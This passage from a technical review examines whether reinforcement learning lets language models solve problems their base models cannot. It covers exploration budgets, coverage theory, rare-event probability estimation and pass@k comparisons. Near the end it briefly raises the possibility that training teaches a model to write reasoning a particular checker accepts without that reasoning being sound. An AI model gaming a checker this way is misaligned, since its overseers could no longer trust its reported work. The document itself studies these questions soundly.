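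The figure of 35 may not hold for large models. The models tested had between 1.3 million and 85 million parameters, and changing the learning rate, optimiser or model size moved the threshold. More generally, learning depends on the number of successful groups, so rarer successes require a larger exploration budget.

In the games, learning also spread between prompts. The model usually learned to switch tools for all nine tested combinations of obstacle and tool or for none. In one run, it never tried the alternative tool on one of the nine, yet its probability of using that tool there rose by 93 percentage points. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) reports much less sharing when an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on physics problems. Reward raised the success rate on a problem only after the model had sampled a success on that problem. The nine puzzle rules all have the same structure,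 whereas physics problems often need different principles, so the budget for a varied training set is probably closer to the per-prompt figure.

### What a very large budget could reach

The computing power needed for rollouts sets a rough ceiling on how many a well-funded laboratory can generate. Generating a token takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter, so a 10,000-token response from a model with 100 billion active parameters takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations. A laboratory that used 10²⁶ operations on rollouts alone could generate about 50 billion such responses. The table compares this hypothetical run, spread over 100,000 prompts, with the one by Sun and colleagues.

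| Rollouts that count towards the skill | Number | Rarest success with a 95% chance of appearing once (3/N) | Rarest success with even odds of being learned (35/N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, one puzzle alone | 466 | 1 in 155 | none, with only 29 groups |
| Sun and colleagues, all puzzles together | 345,600 | 1 in 115,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| Hypothetical run, one prompt alone | 500,000 | 1 in 170,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
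| Hypothetical run, all prompts together | 50 billion | 1 in 17 billion | 1 in 1.4 billion |

The last column applies the threshold from tiny models to much larger ones, so it only indicates the order of magnitude. The gap between separate and shared skills depends much less on that threshold. Even with an enormous budget, a run that has to solve each prompt separately can't learn from success rates much below one in 100,000, while a skill shared by every prompt might be learnable from a rate of one in a billion.

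No plausible exploration budget is large enough to find an extremely rare success. A success with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ would need more than 10¹⁹ times as many rollouts as the hypothetical run, unless training first made it more likely. Theorists have also proved similar lower bounds for classes of algorithms.

### Zero successes in N tries

These thresholds are useful only if p is known, but the successes of most interest are too rare to measure by ordinary sampling. If N tries produce no success, the simplest estimate is a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/N, because with any larger p the chance of seeing no success would be below 5%.

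Sun and colleagues' base model solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. For a single puzzle, this shows only that the success probability was probably below 2.3%. All 12,800 failures put the average across puzzles below about one in 4,300. At one in 4,300, a training run with 768 rollouts a step would still produce a success about every six steps. A pass@128 of zero therefore doesn't show that training will start without any reward, although in this case RL with only a pass/fail reward did stall.

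The bound assumes independent samples, a reliable grader and the same sampling settings in the test as in training. It gives no lower limit, because 12,800 failures would be expected whether the true probability is one in a billion or 10⁻⁵⁰. In a large set of problems, it can also be wrong for some. Among 100 problems whose true probability is exactly 3/N, about five will show no success in N samples.

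Small positive counts can also mislead, especially when researchers use them to choose problems. Zhang and colleagues selected eight problems that the base and RL models had both failed in all 16 attempts, but that the base model had solved at least once with the RL model's tokens inserted. The base model's accuracy with these insertions was 9.4% in the samples used for selection, but fell to 3.6% with 256 samples.

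### The likelihood of a reference solution

If a correct solution is already known, a single pass through the model gives its probability without sampling. That probability is a lower bound on the success probability, which is the sum over all correct responses. But for a long solution the bound is too low to be useful, because any single long response is extremely improbable.

Wu and colleagues used their main base model to measure the perplexity of solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Perplexity is e raised to the average surprisal per token. R1's solutions had a perplexity of 1.24 on AIME 2024 problems that the base model could solve but its RL-trained version couldn't, which means a typical token probability of 81%.

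A per-token average can obscure the step that makes a problem hard. If one necessary token in a 3,000-token solution had a probability of one in a billion, that token would raise the solution's perplexity only from 1.24 to 1.25, but it would make success practically impossible to sample.

Perplexity also depends heavily on the source of the solution. On the AIME 2024 problems that neither model solved, the base model's perplexity was 1.82 for R1's solutions and 8.76 for Claude's. The base model had learned from R1's writing, so familiarity with R1's style probably explains much of the difference. Perplexity was lower on the problems the base model could solve, so it may help rank problems when all the solutions come from one source. However, it can't be converted into a success probability.

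### Extrapolating from the observed tail

Researchers can also measure less extreme cases and extend the trend. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this for harmful outputs in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each query in a small test set, they estimated the probability that the model would produce a given behaviour, then used the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest in a much larger set.

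The method assumes that each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of the highest probability by the same factor. If the top 1% of queries start at 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% at 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third, so the top 0.01% should start at about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%. The assumption follows from a standard result about extreme values, provided the distribution has the right kind of tail and the test set is large enough to reach that tail.

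Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. They underestimated it in 34% of cases. The forecasts are sensitive to which queries are in the test set, and they assume that later queries come from the same distribution.

For RL, this kind of forecast could indicate whether a large collection of prompts contains a few easy enough for learning to start. It doesn't give the success probability for a particular hard prompt, because it extrapolates across queries.

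*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) also extrapolates across problems, by fitting a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, to the success probabilities of a whole benchmark. It then uses the curve to predict average pass@k at large k. The curve assigns no problem a success probability of exactly zero, so every fit implies that pass@k will approach 100% as k grows. A few samples per problem can't distinguish a benchmark where the model can solve every problem from one where it can never solve a tenth of them.

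### Estimating a probability without waiting for a success

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often transformers with one, two or four layers would give a chosen token the highest score on random inputs. The probabilities were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and they used only 65,536 runs of a model to estimate them. To check the estimates, they ran each model on more than 4 billion inputs.

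One approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the rare event is more common. It weights each hit by how much less likely that input was under the original distribution, so a hit on an input that is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution counts as one thousandth of a hit. The other approach works even when no sample produces the event. It splits the model's internal activations into two parts, assumes the parts are independent, and recombines them in every possible pairing, so 65,536 samples yield about 4 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling was more accurate overall.

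Parulekar and Liu (2026) retested these methods on the same task in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no hits and returned zero, while the recombination method gave estimates that were too high because the two parts weren't independent. They also noted that Wu and Hilton had adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Their own method, which multiplies the probabilities of a series of easier intermediate events, had less bias, but its errors varied more from token to token.

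Both of these papers study random inputs, whereas RL depends on random responses to a fixed prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to that case in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They made harmful responses more common by adding a vector to the model's internal activations, then reweighted the results. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful response 95% of the time.

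Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹ by training a copy of the model to produce the event more often. For events rarer than 10⁻⁷ in GPT-2, 128 samples from the trained copy gave estimates that were usually within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. If the copy misses one of the main ways the event can happen, the estimate will usually be too low, and the samples may not reveal the error.

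Success on a hard reasoning problem is a more difficult target. Angell and colleagues needed examples of harmful and harmless behaviour to build their vector, and Yang and colleagues needed a smooth score that training could push towards the event. Neither is readily available for a proof that no model has yet found.

If RL has already succeeded, we can sample successes from the RL-trained model and, in principle, reweight them to estimate how rare they were for the base model. But each weight is a product of probability ratios over thousands of tokens, so the weights can vary widely. If their logarithms follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, a reliable estimate takes about 8,000 times as many successful samples as it would with equal weights. At a standard deviation of 5, it takes about 70 billion times as many.

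## Coverage: what is proved about the cost of rare responses

The calculations so far assume that training waits for a rare success to turn up in its rollouts. An algorithm that searched more deliberately might need fewer attempts, and theorists have proved limits on how many it could save. Most of these limits depend on the coverage coefficient, the largest factor by which a target policy π* raises the probability of any response above its base-model value:

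C = sup π*(y|x) / π_base(y|x).

The supremum, sup, is the largest value of the ratio over all prompts x and responses y.

### From coverage to a number of samples

Rejection sampling can produce one sample from the target policy using C base-model samples on average. It draws a response y from the base model and keeps it with probability π*(y|x) / (C · π_base(y|x)), which is never above 1. The responses it keeps follow the target distribution exactly. If the target policy always succeeds, the base model's success probability must be at least 1/C, so getting a success from the base model takes at most C samples on average.

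The coefficient C depends on the target. If the base model solves a problem with probability p, removing the failures from its distribution gives a target that always succeeds and has C = 1/p. A target that puts all its probability on one particular 1,000-token solution might have C = 10²¹⁷, even if half of the base model's samples are correct. The coefficient is therefore informative only for targets that keep the base model's variety.

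With a KL penalty of weight β and a reward of 0 or 1, the best policy multiplies the probability of each correct response by e^(1/β)/Z, where Z = 1 − p + p·e^(1/β). For a single prompt, this gives

C = 1 / (p + (1 − p)·e^(−1/β)),

which is within a factor of two of the smaller of 1/p and e^(1/β). At β = 0.05, the cap e^(1/β) is e²⁰, or about 4.9 × 10⁸.

| Base success probability | Average samples to first success | Coverage coefficient at β = 0.05 | Success probability of the best policy |
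|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 | 1,000 | over 99.99% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 998,000 | 99.8% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion | 330 million | 33% |
| 10⁻¹² | 1 trillion | 480 million | 0.05% |

In the last row, C is only 480 million although a success takes a trillion samples. The best policy at this β succeeds just 0.05% of the time, so a learner can imitate it almost perfectly without ever finding a success. The cap marks roughly where the penalty outweighs the reward for a success, so e²⁰ samples may not be enough to find one.

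### Reward queries and sampling queries

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count reward queries, the responses that the learner submits for scoring, separately from sampling queries, the responses that it generates. The number of sampling queries sets a minimum for the learner's computing time. GRPO scores every rollout, so its two counts are equal. The counts can differ greatly when scoring is expensive. If a human expert has to check each proof, for instance, it makes sense to generate thousands and submit only a few.

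In this framework, the learner can access the model only by sampling from it. Each query returns a response and its features, a list of d numbers that describe the response. Under weak access the learner can sample only from the base model, while under strong access it can also sample from any policy it could train.

The policies all have a simple form, called linear softmax:

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(⟨θ, φ(x,y)⟩ / β).

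Here φ(x,y) is the list of features, θ is a list of d adjustable weights, and ⟨θ, φ⟩ is the sum of each weight times its feature. Training changes θ but not the features, which is roughly like training only the last layer of a network. Foster and colleagues also assume that the best policy under the KL penalty has this form. Differences in reward between responses are therefore linear in the features, so scores for a few well-chosen responses can predict the scores of the rest.

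### What active exploration saves

Most RL for language models explores passively, sampling from the current policy with no special effort to try anything new. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) proved a limit for one such method, Online DPO. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a policy directly on judgements of which of two responses is better, and the online version keeps collecting new pairs from the current policy. Even with only two possible responses, Online DPO has a substantial chance, for some base models, of staying well short of the optimum for ½·e^(1/(8β)) rounds, because the better response is so rare at the start that the algorithm may never try it.

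Foster and colleagues give the general form of this limit. When d is a small constant, Online DPO needs a number of reward queries at least proportional to

min{C, e^(R_max/β)},

where R_max is the range of the reward, which is 1 for a pass/fail score. The constants matter a great deal here. At β = 0.05, e^(R_max/β) is 4.9 × 10⁸, but the explicit formula from Xie and colleagues guarantees only about six wasted rounds. At β = 0.01, it guarantees about 134,000.

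Xie and colleagues then created XPO by changing one line of Online DPO to make it explore actively. In each round, XPO draws one response from the current policy and one from the base model. Its training objective rewards the policy for giving less probability to the responses drawn from the base model. Among policies that fit the scores equally well, XPO therefore favors those that put more probability on unfamiliar responses. Scoring an unfamiliar response either identifies a good response or reduces the remaining uncertainty.

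For linear softmax policies, XPO needs at most about d²/ε² reward queries to come within ε of the optimum, ignoring constants and logarithms. This bound doesn't include the coverage coefficient. XPO's general guarantee instead uses coverability, which measures how well the best possible sampling distribution would cover all the policies under consideration. With two possible responses, coverability is at most 2, because a coin toss gives each a probability of one half, however rare one is under the base model.

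The saving is clearest when β is very small. At β = 0.05, with 8,000 features and ε = 0.1, d²/ε² is 6.4 × 10⁹, which is more than e²⁰ (about 4.9 × 10⁸), so the theorem doesn't show that XPO would beat blind sampling. XPO might still do much better than its guarantee.

### Why the computation remains expensive

XPO reduces the number of responses that need scoring, but finding good candidates to score can still be expensive. Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm in their framework must either score at least an eighth of all possible responses or make a number of sampling queries at least proportional to

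min{e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C}.

This holds even with strong access. The proof uses one prompt and one hidden response that earns the reward. The base model nearly always gives a useless response and very occasionally the hidden one. The useless response has features of zero, so however often the learner sees it, the learner gets no information about which weights would make the hidden response more likely. The learner can guess weights, but in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the correct one and barely raises the hidden response's probability. The alternative is to keep sampling until the hidden response appears.

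Because it assumes strong access, this bound applies even if the policy changes during training. Such changes don't help in this example because no intermediate response earns a reward that could move the policy in the right direction.

At β = 0.05, the middle term is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the first term is at least as large once there are 8,000 features. The proved minimum is therefore about 22,000 samples, up to an unspecified constant, which would fit into 29 training steps of the size Sun and colleagues used. The informal version, min{C, e^(R_max/β)}, might suggest a minimum of 4.9 × 10⁸. At β = 0.02, with at least 125,000 features, the proved minimum rises to about 7 × 10¹⁰, more than the 50 billion rollouts in the hypothetical run.

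The exponent in the middle term is half that of the cap because the proof needs a hidden response that is still worth finding. If the response has base probability e⁻¹⁰, the best policy at β = 0.05 gains about 0.5 after the KL penalty is subtracted. At e⁻²⁰, it gains only 0.03, so an algorithm that missed the response would still be close to optimal.

### An algorithm that nearly meets the bound

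Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that draws a number of samples equal to C times a polynomial in the other quantities. It needs only weak access and works in two phases.

1. For each prompt, the algorithm draws many pairs of responses from the base model. It pays for scores only when the difference between the two responses' features points in a direction that the pairs already scored don't cover. A space with d dimensions has only so many new directions, so the number of scored pairs stays small however many pairs the algorithm draws.
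2. The algorithm fits a linear model of the reward to these scores. It then uses rejection sampling to pick out base-model responses with high predicted reward, scores them, refits the model and repeats. It ignores predictions in directions that the first phase didn't cover.

The polynomial is large. With β and ε both at 0.05 and 100 features, the formulas give about 4 million reward queries and 6 × 10¹⁵ · C sampling queries, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The policy that SpannerSampling produces also needs up to about C base-model samples for every answer, because successful responses are still rare under the base model. Ordinary RL instead changes the weights so that a successful response takes few samples to generate.

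This reliance on extra sampling has a theoretical justification. An algorithm that explores only with linear softmax policies provably can't be efficient in both reward queries and computing time if a version of the exponential time hypothesis holds. That hypothesis is a standard conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve. XPO explores in this way, so no implementation of it can then be fast in every case.

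### Exploring one step at a time

For long responses, C can be very large even when every step is easy. In the earlier twenty-step example, the base model had a 50% chance of success at each step. A target policy that always succeeds only doubles the probability of each step, but over twenty steps the doublings multiply, so C is 2^20, or about a million.

Foster and colleagues define a per-token coefficient, the largest factor by which the target raises the probability of any single token given the text before it. In this example it is 2. Their second algorithm, MultiTurnSpannerSampling, has resource requirements that are polynomial in this per-token coefficient, the length and the other quantities. It returns to unfinished responses, samples different continuations, and learns the value of each position, starting from the last token and working backwards. Each step can be a single token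 or a longer piece of text, such as a lemma in a proof.

This algorithm receives scores only for complete responses, but it needs the strong assumption that the best policy chooses each token by a linear softmax over the features of the text so far. A reward that is linear in the features of the whole response doesn't guarantee this. When the assumption holds, the features of an unfinished response indicate how promising it is, so the learner can apply what it learns from one unfinished response to others. This largely makes up for the lack of partial credit. The authors call the result a proof of concept, and its polynomial is much worse than SpannerSampling's.

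### The cost of sharpening

Coverage also limits training that adds no outside information. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) study "sharpening", in which a model learns to give the responses it already scores most highly. In their main case, the score is the model's probability for the whole response. A model can easily compute the probability of a given response, but finding the most probable response can be intractable.

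"Self-Improvement in Language Models: The Sharpening Mechanism" uses a different coverage coefficient, the average over prompts of 1/π_base(y*|x), where y* is the most probable response. It proves that, for a worst-case family of models, any method that samples responses and looks up their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to this coefficient divided by ε², where ε is the share of prompts on which sharpening may fail. Drawing many responses to each prompt and fine-tuning the model on the most probable one nearly achieves this bound.

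Because the coefficient is an average of reciprocal probabilities, a few prompts can dominate it. If one prompt in a million has a top response with a probability of 10⁻¹², that prompt adds a million to the average. Taking more samples on harder prompts makes the total number of samples needed grow as 1/ε instead of 1/ε². Adding XPO's exploration bonus can remove the dependence on coverage if the family of models has enough structure.

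Even if RL only sharpens its base model, as one side of the dispute holds, it can therefore take a lot of computation. Sharpening doesn't have to put all the probability on one response, because once a response has a probability above one half, always picking the most probable next token is certain to produce it.

### Why pre-training loss doesn't predict coverage

*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model's pre-training loss can be a poor predictor of its coverage. The loss averages surprisal over all text, whereas success after many samples depends on the worst-covered responses.

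Suppose one model makes every good response e times too rare, and another makes 1% of them e¹⁰⁰ times too rare and gives the rest the right probability. Both have an average log loss about 1 nat per response higher than a perfect model's. Drawing three times as many samples makes up for the first model's error, but no practical number of samples recovers the 1% that the second model is missing.

To capture this difference, *The Coverage Principle* replaces the single largest ratio with a coverage profile. For each N, the profile gives the share of the target's responses that are at least N times less likely under the model than under the target. The profile determines, up to constant factors, how far the best of about N samples falls short of the target.

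The loss limits the coverage profile, but the limit is often too loose to be useful. For a failure rate of ε, it implies that roughly e^(KL/ε) samples are enough, where KL is the divergence of the model from its training data over a whole response. That divergence usually grows with length. If it is 50 nats and ε is 10%, the formula gives e⁵⁰⁰ samples. In experiments on a graph reasoning task, the divergence grew with response length but coverage didn't. During training, the divergence kept falling even when coverage got worse, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss wasn't the best for pass@k at large k.

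Chen, Huang and colleagues also show that next-token prediction improves coverage faster than the loss alone would suggest, assuming the training data contain good responses to the task.

### Results from 2026

Good coverage at the start doesn't guarantee that RL will keep it. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) gives an example with C = 6. The best response has a base probability of 1/6 and a reward of 1. Another has a probability of 1/3 and a reward just below 1, and a large number of useless responses share the remaining half. Blind sampling would find the best response in about six attempts. But REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, first shifts probability towards the more common response and makes the best one exponentially rare, even when it computes every update exactly. The best response can overtake the other one only later in training.

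RL can also remove coverage of problems outside the training set. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) models RL as keeping some of the base model's strategies and rescaling their probabilities. If none of the kept strategies works on a new problem, the RL policy never solves it, while the base model still has a small chance on each sample and is more likely to solve it given enough samples.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove a less favorable bound for outcome rewards. They assume that each prompt has exactly one correct response and don't assume that the reward is linear in the features. In the worst case, a failed attempt rules out only that one response, so active exploration no longer saves reward queries. To reach an error rate of ε, any algorithm then needs a number of reward queries that grows in proportion to 1/Q(ε), where Q(ε)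 is the base model's success probability on a prompt harder than all but a share ε of the others. For an error rate of 5%, that is a prompt harder than 95% of the others. If the base model does no better on that prompt than random guessing, the algorithm needs about kᴺ reward queries for a response of N tokens and a vocabulary of size k.

The same paper shows that partial credit can reduce the worst case from about kᴺ to about Nk if a checker can confirm after each token that the response is still correct. For 20 tokens (N) with 10 options each (k), that is 200 instead of 10²⁰. In the paper's synthetic experiments, success probabilities that started near zero stayed there under outcome rewards but rose when the model received a reward for each correct step.

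*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested coverage directly by rewarding models for producing a target string, with less clear results. Qwen2-7B, which produced the string about 3.5% of the time, learned after a plateau of 40 steps. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned. The paper treats this as evidence for a coverage threshold, but at 0.5%, about one in 200 rollouts should succeed, so coverage alone doesn't explain the failure. The length of the run, the need for repeated successes or differences between the two models may matter more.

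### How real training departs from the premises

The lower bound on sampling assumes that only the successful response earns a reward and that no other response contains a clue to it. Practical methods avoid the bound by dropping one of these assumptions.

The least realistic assumption is that features are fixed. Training a real network changes its internal features, so rewarding common responses can also make a related rare one more or less likely, and the theory doesn't predict which. The guarantees for SpannerSampling also depend on fixed features, and Foster and colleagues regard extending them to general networks as perhaps the most important open question.

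Developers also have more than sampling access, since they can read the probability of every possible next token. If the hidden response in the proof were a single token, one pass through the model would reveal it, because only that token and the useless one would have a probability above zero. A real model gives every token some probability, so developers would still have to decide which rare tokens to try. Training on worked solutions departs further from the premise of sampling-only access, because the correct response no longer has to come from the model.

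With partial credit, complete success is no longer the only way to earn a reward. Sun and colleagues began training with a reward for the share of tests passed. This method depends on the score rising as the model gets closer to a real solution, but a program can pass many easy tests without being close to passing them all.

Finally, the lower bound assumes a single prompt, so the learner has no easier problem to practise on. The bound therefore doesn't apply to a curriculum that starts with easier prompts. Such a curriculum works only if the skill carries over to the harder prompts, which happened far more in the tool-switching games of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues than in Yang's physics problems.

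## Effective support: what trained models solve that their base models do not

The proofs so far concern worst cases. To test whether RL enables real models to solve problems that their base models cannot, researchers mostly count the problems each model solves within a fixed number of attempts. A model's effective support at n samples is the set of problems for which at least one of n sampled responses passes the grader. Wu and colleagues call this "empirical support".

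By the pass@k formula, a problem with a success probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 63% chance of entering the model's effective support at n = 1,000 samples, and one at 1 in 10,000 has a 10% chance. Whether such problems are included therefore depends partly on chance, and a larger n tends to bring in problems with lower success probabilities. Any claim that RL did or didn't extend a model's effective support holds only for particular problems, sampling settings and n.

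### Base models catch up when they get more attempts

In their mathematics tests, Yue and colleagues compared four pre-trained models (three sizes of Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3.1-8B) with versions that other researchers had trained with GRPO, with no fine-tuning stage in between. They drew 128 or 1,024 responses to each problem on six benchmarks. The RL models were ahead on a single attempt, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Tests on programming and on problems with images showed the same pattern.

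The lists of solved problems are more informative than the curves. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, including all 19 that its RL version solved. In a sample of LiveCodeBench programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the RL model solved 20, one of which the base model missed. Yang puts the share of problems that only the RL models solved in these experiments at 0–1% on AIME 2024 and MATH500, with up to 1,024 samples.

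In a separate run, Yue and colleagues tested checkpoints on 821 competition problems that they had held out of training:

| GRPO steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps produced most of the gain in accuracy and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. The next 300 raised accuracy by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. Some of the loss may therefore come from training too long on the same 2,000 problems. Reinforce++, another of the six algorithms tested, scored 69.7% at 256 attempts, slightly above the base model.

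A base model's late successes could be lucky guesses, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 such problems it had answered, and the RL model to 23 of its 25. On AIME 2024, after the researchers removed problems that a model could guess without reasoning, the base model had sound solutions to five of six hard problems and the RL model to four of six. These samples are small, but they show that a base model's rare successes can come from sound reasoning.

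Yue and colleagues also make the stronger claim that every line of reasoning in an RL model's responses already exists in the base model. They have much less evidence for this claim, only 16 responses by each model to each of two AIME problems. Measured by perplexity, the RL model's responses were about as predictable to the base model as the more predictable of its own responses, but perplexity can hide a single very improbable step.

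### Problems gained and lost

Two models can solve the same number of problems but different ones, so Wu and colleagues sort each problem into one of four categories: preservation if both models solve it, expansion if only the RL model does, shrinkage if only the base model does, and out of support if neither does. They drew 4,096 or 8,192 samples per problem in mathematics and between 1,024 and 16,384 in other domains. The last row of the table is an exception: it covers only mathematics and uses 256 samples per problem.

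| RL-trained model | Preservation | Expansion | Shrinkage | Out of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

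ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained 48 problems and lost 175. Of the gains, 39 were outside mathematics, in areas such as logic puzzles, science and code.

Sampling noise alone would produce some gains and losses, because a problem near the edge of the set can fall on either side of it by luck. But it should produce about as many gains as losses. If the two were equally likely and the problems independent, a split of 48 gains to 175 losses would practically never happen. A split at least as uneven as OLMo's 83 to 104 would happen about one time in seven, and one at least as uneven as the Phi4 model's 16 to 23 about one time in three. The evidence for a net loss is therefore strong for the ProRL and Skywork models and weak for OLMo and the Phi4 model.

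The preservation column contains some of RL's largest improvements. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL raised accuracy on a single attempt from 12% to 96%. Both models solved every problem given 2,048 attempts, so the comparison counts all of them as preserved. On a counting task, the base model got 4% right on a single attempt and ProRL got 28%. With 1,024 attempts, however, the base model solved 40% and ProRL 30%. The answer is a single number, so guesses may account for part of the base model's lead.

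Wu and colleagues also found three tasks on which ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of samples they tried. These were one-dimensional pattern puzzles, a planning task called boxnet, and graph colouring with 20 vertices.

### Finishing, reliability and reach

A model can fail a problem only because it runs out of tokens. Yang separated this cause from others in 20 released RL models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. All started from "thinking" models, which already write long reasoning before they answer. Each model made eight attempts per problem at several token limits, including the limit used in its training.

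The analysis splits the change in pass@1 into three parts. Two of them are finishing, the gain from completing more answers within the limit, and reliability, the gain from getting more of the completed answers right. Suppose a base model finishes 60% of its attempts and gets half of those right, for a score of 30%. After RL, it finishes 80% and gets 55% of those right, for 44%. Finishing accounts for 0.20 × 0.55, or 11 points, and reliability for 0.60 × 0.05, or 3 points.

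The third part, reach, covers problems that the base model finished eight times and got wrong every time. Yang sets these aside before calculating the other two. If U is this set of problems, U′ is the corresponding set for the RL model, n is the number of problems and s(q) is a model's share of correct attempts on problem q, then

reach = (1/n) · [ Σ_{q in U} s_RL(q) − Σ_{q in U′} s_base(q) ].

The subtraction is needed because eight attempts are so few. A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem fails all eight attempts 17% of the time, so each model will appear to solve some problems that the other can't.

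At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing made up 82% of the change in score. Yang then selected problems on which RL had improved both finishing and accuracy at 4,000 tokens, and gave the base models up to 64,000 tokens. Their accuracy rose from 44% to 80%, compared with 68% for the RL models at 4,000 tokens. At the limits used in training, finishing contributed an average of 1.7 points to the gain on the main set of physics problems, reliability 2.6 and reach 0.3. Reach contributed at most 2.1 points for any model on any of four physics and mathematics sets.

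Yang also rechecked 144 physics problems that only an RL model had solved. The base model got 56 more attempts at each of 121 of these problems and solved 87. On another 22, the two models no longer differed when both generated new answers, and on nine, their answers differed only in form. That left three genuine wins for the RL model. Yang read through the other 23 problems without new attempts and found two more, for a total of five, or 3.5% of the 144.

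The gains in reliability seem to come from more consistent use of steps the base models already produce. In a check of 28 problems that the RL models solved more often than their base models, language-model readers identified 26 decisive steps, all of which appeared in the base models' attempts. For 17 of these steps, some of the base models' wrong attempts stated the step but failed to carry it through.

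Several features of the design make reach small. Reach is a net figure, so losses can offset new successes. It also excludes any problem on which the base model left even one attempt unfinished. These problems accounted for about a third of the gain for models whose base often hit the training limit, and about a tenth for the others. In the second group, the base models solved only 8% of the RL models' wins on these problems even with 64,000 tokens, so a shortage of tokens doesn't explain most of those failures. Counting the excluded problems as unsolved would raise the reach of ProRL v2 to 6.7 points, though no other model tested would exceed about 2. The 3.5% figure also comes from physics, which made up at most about 1% of the stated RL training data for every model except ProRL v2, so it is partly a test of whether mathematical training transfers.

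### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that many of the successes a base model achieves in mathematics only after many attempts are not real solutions. They propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning written before the answer, are correct.

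One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with the version trained by the *DAPO* recipe, using an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to check each chain of thought several times. By ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as usual. By CoT-Pass@K, which also requires the chain of thought to be correct, the RL model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. The gap was smaller on two easier benchmarks, and RL brought no improvement on Minerva.

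Rewarding only the final answer can still favour sound reasoning. Let c be the share of responses with sound reasoning, a the chance that such a response reaches the right answer, and b the chance that a response with faulty reasoning does. The average reward is ca + (1 − c)b. Sound responses average (1 − c)(a − b) above this, and faulty ones average c(a − b) below it. If c is 5%, a is 90% and b is 10%, about two thirds of the correct answers come from faulty reasoning, but the average advantage before GRPO's scaling is +0.76 for a sound response and −0.04 for a faulty one. RL can therefore make real solutions more common while removing lucky guesses, which lowers pass@k at large k.

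The mechanism requires a to be larger than b, and it stops once every answer in a problem's group is correct, because the group then produces no gradient. In a training run that Wen and colleagues reproduced, the model ended up answering most training questions correctly almost every time. On these questions, the median share of correct answers that had sound reasoning was still only about 70%.

The main weakness of this evidence is that it depends on the checker. Wen and colleagues inspected cases by hand and agreed with its rejections, but they acknowledge that RL may instead teach a model to write reasoning in which this particular checker finds no error. Yue and colleagues' hand checks showed no advantage for RL on hard AIME problems, but they covered a smaller model and only a handful of problems, so they don't refute the result for the 32-billion-parameter model.

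Code avoids most of this difficulty because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed ahead of its distilled base model at large k on most of six versions of LiveCodeBench. Another RL model, Skywork-OR1, differed from its base at large k only on medium and hard problems. The two code models tested by Yue and colleagues fell behind their base models at large k. Wu and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B gained 23 problems outside mathematics and lost 47, but those totals mix code with logic, science and factual questions. Results for code seem to depend on the training recipe and the difficulty of the problems.

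### Longer training, weaker bases and tools

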